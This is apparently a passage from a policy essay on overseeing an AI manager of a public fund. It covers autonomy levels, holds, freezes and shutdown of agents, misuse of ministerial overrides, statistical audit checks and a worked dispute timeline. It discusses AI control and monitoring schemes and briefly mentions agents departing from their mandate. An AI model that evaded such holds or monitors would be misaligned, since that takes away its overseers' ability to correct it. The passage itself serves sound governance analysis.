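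In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), of the AI laboratory at the Spanish bank Santander, simulated 200 credit-scoring components. Every component passed its own equal-treatment checks on every decision, but the gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When a monitor watched all the components together and could reduce their authority, the gap stayed at about 5 points. They chose the conditions to illustrate the problem and make no claim about real lending.

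The proposed remedy is the closest published match to the intervention ladder. It gives each agent one of five levels of autonomy, from review of every output to audit afterward. A violation can lower the agent's level immediately, and raising it again requires formal approval. If problems continue, the bank isolates the agent and finally shuts it down. Lowering autonomy would add a useful step to the ladder, between overriding one trade and replacing the manager. For three months, for example, the board could require approval for every sale above five days' trading volume and leave the AI manager free to make other decisions.

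*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent loses its authority only after a severe anomaly, while unusual payments and high-impact trades go to a person.

*AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that spend money for a person, reverses the arm's-length order. Actions that pass every check need no approval, actions that fail a check need the person's confirmation, and critical changes to the rules need biometric proof that the person is present. This order fits the table, because one rule change can move more money than years of single trades.

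Automatic triggers need more care. In *AgentCity* (2026), an agent freezes when its reasoning departs from its mandate by more than two standard deviations. If such departures followed a normal distribution, about 23 of a fund's 1,000 daily proposals would cause a freeze. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), automatic shutdown works only for events that somebody foresaw and specified, so the fund also needs a hold that a person can impose.

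All these schemes deal mainly with an agent that misbehaves, but a public fund also has to deal with a person who misuses the stop. *AgentCity* separates the people who set its thresholds from the panel that holds the override, which would help.

### Where pressure goes when one power is closed

Suppose Company A's chairman owns a 5% stake worth $5 billion. If the fund's sale pushes the share price down by 6.3%, he loses $315 million, at least for a while. He would still face that loss if the override were abolished, so he will look for another way to stop the sale. He could ask for a rule that protects large employers, which would be a disguised order. He could also help a friend join the fund's board, or suggest a supplier whose system favors companies like his.

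Governments have similarly found ways around obstacles. Australia's ministers drafted their ban on wind investments after the Senate had twice stopped them from abolishing the corporation. British ministers lost in the Supreme Court in 2020 and got the power they wanted from Parliament two years later. Neither government hid its aim or sought private gain.

Appointments may be especially hard to protect in the United States. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts how, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. If that ruling applied to the board of a federal fund, a rule like Canada's, which allows dismissal only for cause, might not survive there. A ban on overrides would then achieve little, because the president could replace directors until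 the board did what he wanted.

A software update could also change the mandate without going through the procedure for changing it. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal test for when an update to a government AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies and must follow the amendment procedure. A fund could run the old and new versions on the same portfolio. If their results differ clearly more than the results of two runs of the old version, the update would need the same notice and review as a new mandate.

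A narrow, lawful override brings some of the political pressure on the fund into the open, but a minister with a bad reason will still prefer a quieter route. A drafter can compare the routes by counting the people outside the minister's office who would have to know about a favour for it to work. If an override needs twenty and a change to the benchmark's index rules needs three, lobbyists will focus on the index rules.

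### When repeated overrides should become a rule

If the owner blocks the sale of three large employers in one year, it is running a jobs policy that nobody has adopted. A rule on repeated overrides would require it either to propose that policy as a mandate change or to stop making such overrides.

The rule has clear advantages, because Parliament would debate the policy and the policy would also cover employers with no connections in government. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a similar process for banks, in which violations and near misses lead to new versions of the policy, with staff testing each version before adopting it.

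A rule that requires a mandate amendment after three overrides of the same kind can make an owner's bad habit last. Three vetoes might keep $6 billion in three companies, while an amendment covering forty employers could tie up $200 billion. The rule also doesn't help with some faults. If a faulty data feed causes three mistaken sales, the fund needs a new data feed, and amending the mandate would do nothing. An owner who had used two overrides might also hesitate to use a third on a real error, or describe it as a different kind to avoid the rule.

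An honest owner would also set off the rule fairly often by chance. If the owner overrides four trades a year and each is equally likely to be any of five kinds, at least three will be of the same kind in about 14% of years.

These objections are reasons for a rule that requires the owner to choose a response but doesn't prescribe which one. After the third override of one kind in twelve months, the owner could have 60 trading days to propose a mandate change, have the board repair a technical fault, or give up overrides of that kind for two years. The auditor would decide which overrides count as the same kind. Short holds would remain available throughout, and any new rule would still have to pass the test for disguised orders.

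### Checks an auditor can compute

Each override can have a respectable reason while the whole set favours the governing party. Suppose the owner has used 12 overrides, and 10 of them favoured companies in districts that the governing party holds. Those districts contain half of the fund's assets. If politics played no part, each override would be like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely outcomes, of which 66 have exactly ten heads, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. The chance of ten or more is therefore

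(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 1.9%.

That is low enough to justify an investigation, but the answer depends on what the auditor compares the overrides with.

| Overrides favouring government-held districts | Share expected without bias | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 10 of 12 | 70% | 25% |
| 10 of 14 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 4 of 4 | 50% | 6.3% |

It would be better to compare the overrides with the trades the owner could have overridden than with the fund's assets. If 70% of the AI manager's planned large sales were in government-held districts, ten of twelve overrides falling there would be unremarkable. A minister could also hide a pattern by adding two harmless overrides in opposition districts, which raises the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance to 9%. In the first years there are too few overrides to test. Even four out of four in government-held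 districts doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold, and at two overrides a year, twelve would take six years, longer than most ministers stay in office.

The count also gives a $10 million veto the same weight as a $3 billion one. It misses disguised orders, errors that the owner chose not to stop, and private ties that have nothing to do with districts. An auditor could look for private ties directly, but would not find them all. *Growth by Intervention* (2026), a study of Hungarian construction, counts a company as politically connected if a controlling owner or senior manager has held public office or has a documented close relationship with someone who has. By that definition, six of the ten largest firms were connected domestic firms in 2024. The study treats such counts as a minimum, because holding companies, nominees and informal contacts can hide a connection.

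The dates of overrides are easier to check. *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) reports that when American counties competed for companies by offering subsidies, winning had a larger effect on bond yields if a local election was closely contested or coming up soon. This may be because politicians then bid more aggressively. If a fund's owner faces an election every four years, the last six months make up an eighth of the term. If 12 overrides were spread randomly over the term, five or more would fall in those six months only about 1% of the time.

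The auditor can also check how the share price moved before each override became public. With a daily volatility of 2%, the average five-day move across 12 unrelated overrides should be within about 2.6% of zero. A larger average rise before vetoes of planned sales would suggest that somebody knew in advance, unless good news about the companies explains it.

Comparing the AI manager's stored proposals with the fund's actual trades produces more false alarms. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), by the trading firm Hygentra, reports that 323 of 2,627 closed positions (12.3%) ended for reasons other than the agent's own exit rules. Many of these closures came from routine reconciliation. But for twelve days in August, a configuration setting also switched off the automatic stops that limit losses, which the firm classes as a human or infrastructure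 event. At a public fund, somebody could use such a setting to override many trades without signing an order.

An auditor who runs twenty unrelated checks at the 2% level has about a one in three chance of a false alarm even if the owner is honest. The auditor should therefore publish the list of checks in advance and treat one bad result as a reason to read the files. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies publish how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which they consider more informative than the number of times anyone used a stop. The same figure would help the auditor read the files. If the board approved all 12 of the minister's requests exactly as she wrote them, the challenges probably meant little.

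### The Company A dispute from objection to closure

The minister objects at the end of day 30, when the fund has sold $900 million of the planned $3 billion. Every step after that needs a deadline. Human oversight has to consist of "an actual decision right and response window", as *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) puts it.

| Trading day | Who acts | What happens | What the public learns |
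|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | The minister | She files a written objection that names a fault, and the national auditor logs it | Nothing yet |
| 31 | The board's duty officer | A five-day hold begins | A hold exists, without the company's name |
| 31 to 34 | Engineers and the auditor | They rerun the decision and check 60 other trades | Nothing |
| 35 | The board and the auditor | They decide, or the hold lapses and the sale resumes | The hold has ended, and whether there was a fault |
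| 36 to 65 | The AI manager | It sells another $900 million under a corrected plan | Nothing about the company |
| 66 | The board | It publishes the objection, the test results and the decision | The company, the fault and who decided |
| By 86 | A parliamentary committee | It reviews the case, because the auditor took part in the decision | The committee's report |

An honest minister writes that the AI manager counted a debt twice and adds that Company A's finance director told her. Using this source is acceptable because the company knows its accounts best. A captured minister may call the fund's chief executive instead of filing a written objection, or file a reason that nobody can check, such as damage to confidence in the company. But her staff could still draft a perfect objection, so the first step is rarely conclusive.

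The duty officer imposes the hold because the claim is specific and easy to test. The fund should have rehearsed imposing a hold, since Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

The tests show that the minister was partly right. With the debt corrected, the AI manager would sell $1.8 billion of the shares in total instead of $3 billion, so it has $900 million left to sell. The auditor also finds the error in nine of the 60 other trades. The board orders a correction to the software, and staff check the debt figures for every large sale by hand until the new version passes its tests. The mandate was not at fault, so it does not need to change.

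Honest and captured owners are most likely to behave differently at this point. The error was real, but it justifies stopping only $1.2 billion of the sale. An honest minister accepts that, perhaps unhappily, while a captured one argues that a manager capable of such a mistake shouldn't sell any of the shares, or asks for a second hold on a new ground, which the law doesn't allow.

If she still wants to protect jobs, she can propose the rule against cutting stakes in large employers. With 30 trading days' notice, a rule proposed on day 36 couldn't take effect until day 66, after the last sale. The published simulation would probably show that all the money the rule moved was in Company A. Alternatively, she can ask parliament for $900 million to buy the remaining shares through the separate account. A minister who cares mainly about the jobs has a good reason to try this, because it works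 in time. One who is repaying the chairman would rather not explain the expense to her colleagues. An honest minister might also avoid it if the budget were short, so her choice is only weak evidence of her motive. In this example she asks, and parliament votes against the request on day 50.

The AI manager sells the last shares on day 65, and the board publishes the file the next day. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the public summary include the decision-maker's name, whether anyone challenged the decision and what happened. Only the supervisor would receive the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object safely. The board may withhold other details only if it states why and for how long. A captured owner will probably press for secrecy at this point by calling the file commercially sensitive, although the fund has finished trading.

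The committee compares the log with the trades, adds the hold to the auditor's count of overrides and closes the case by day 86. It should review the case again a year later, when two directors' terms may have ended and Company A's former finance director may be a candidate to replace one of them.
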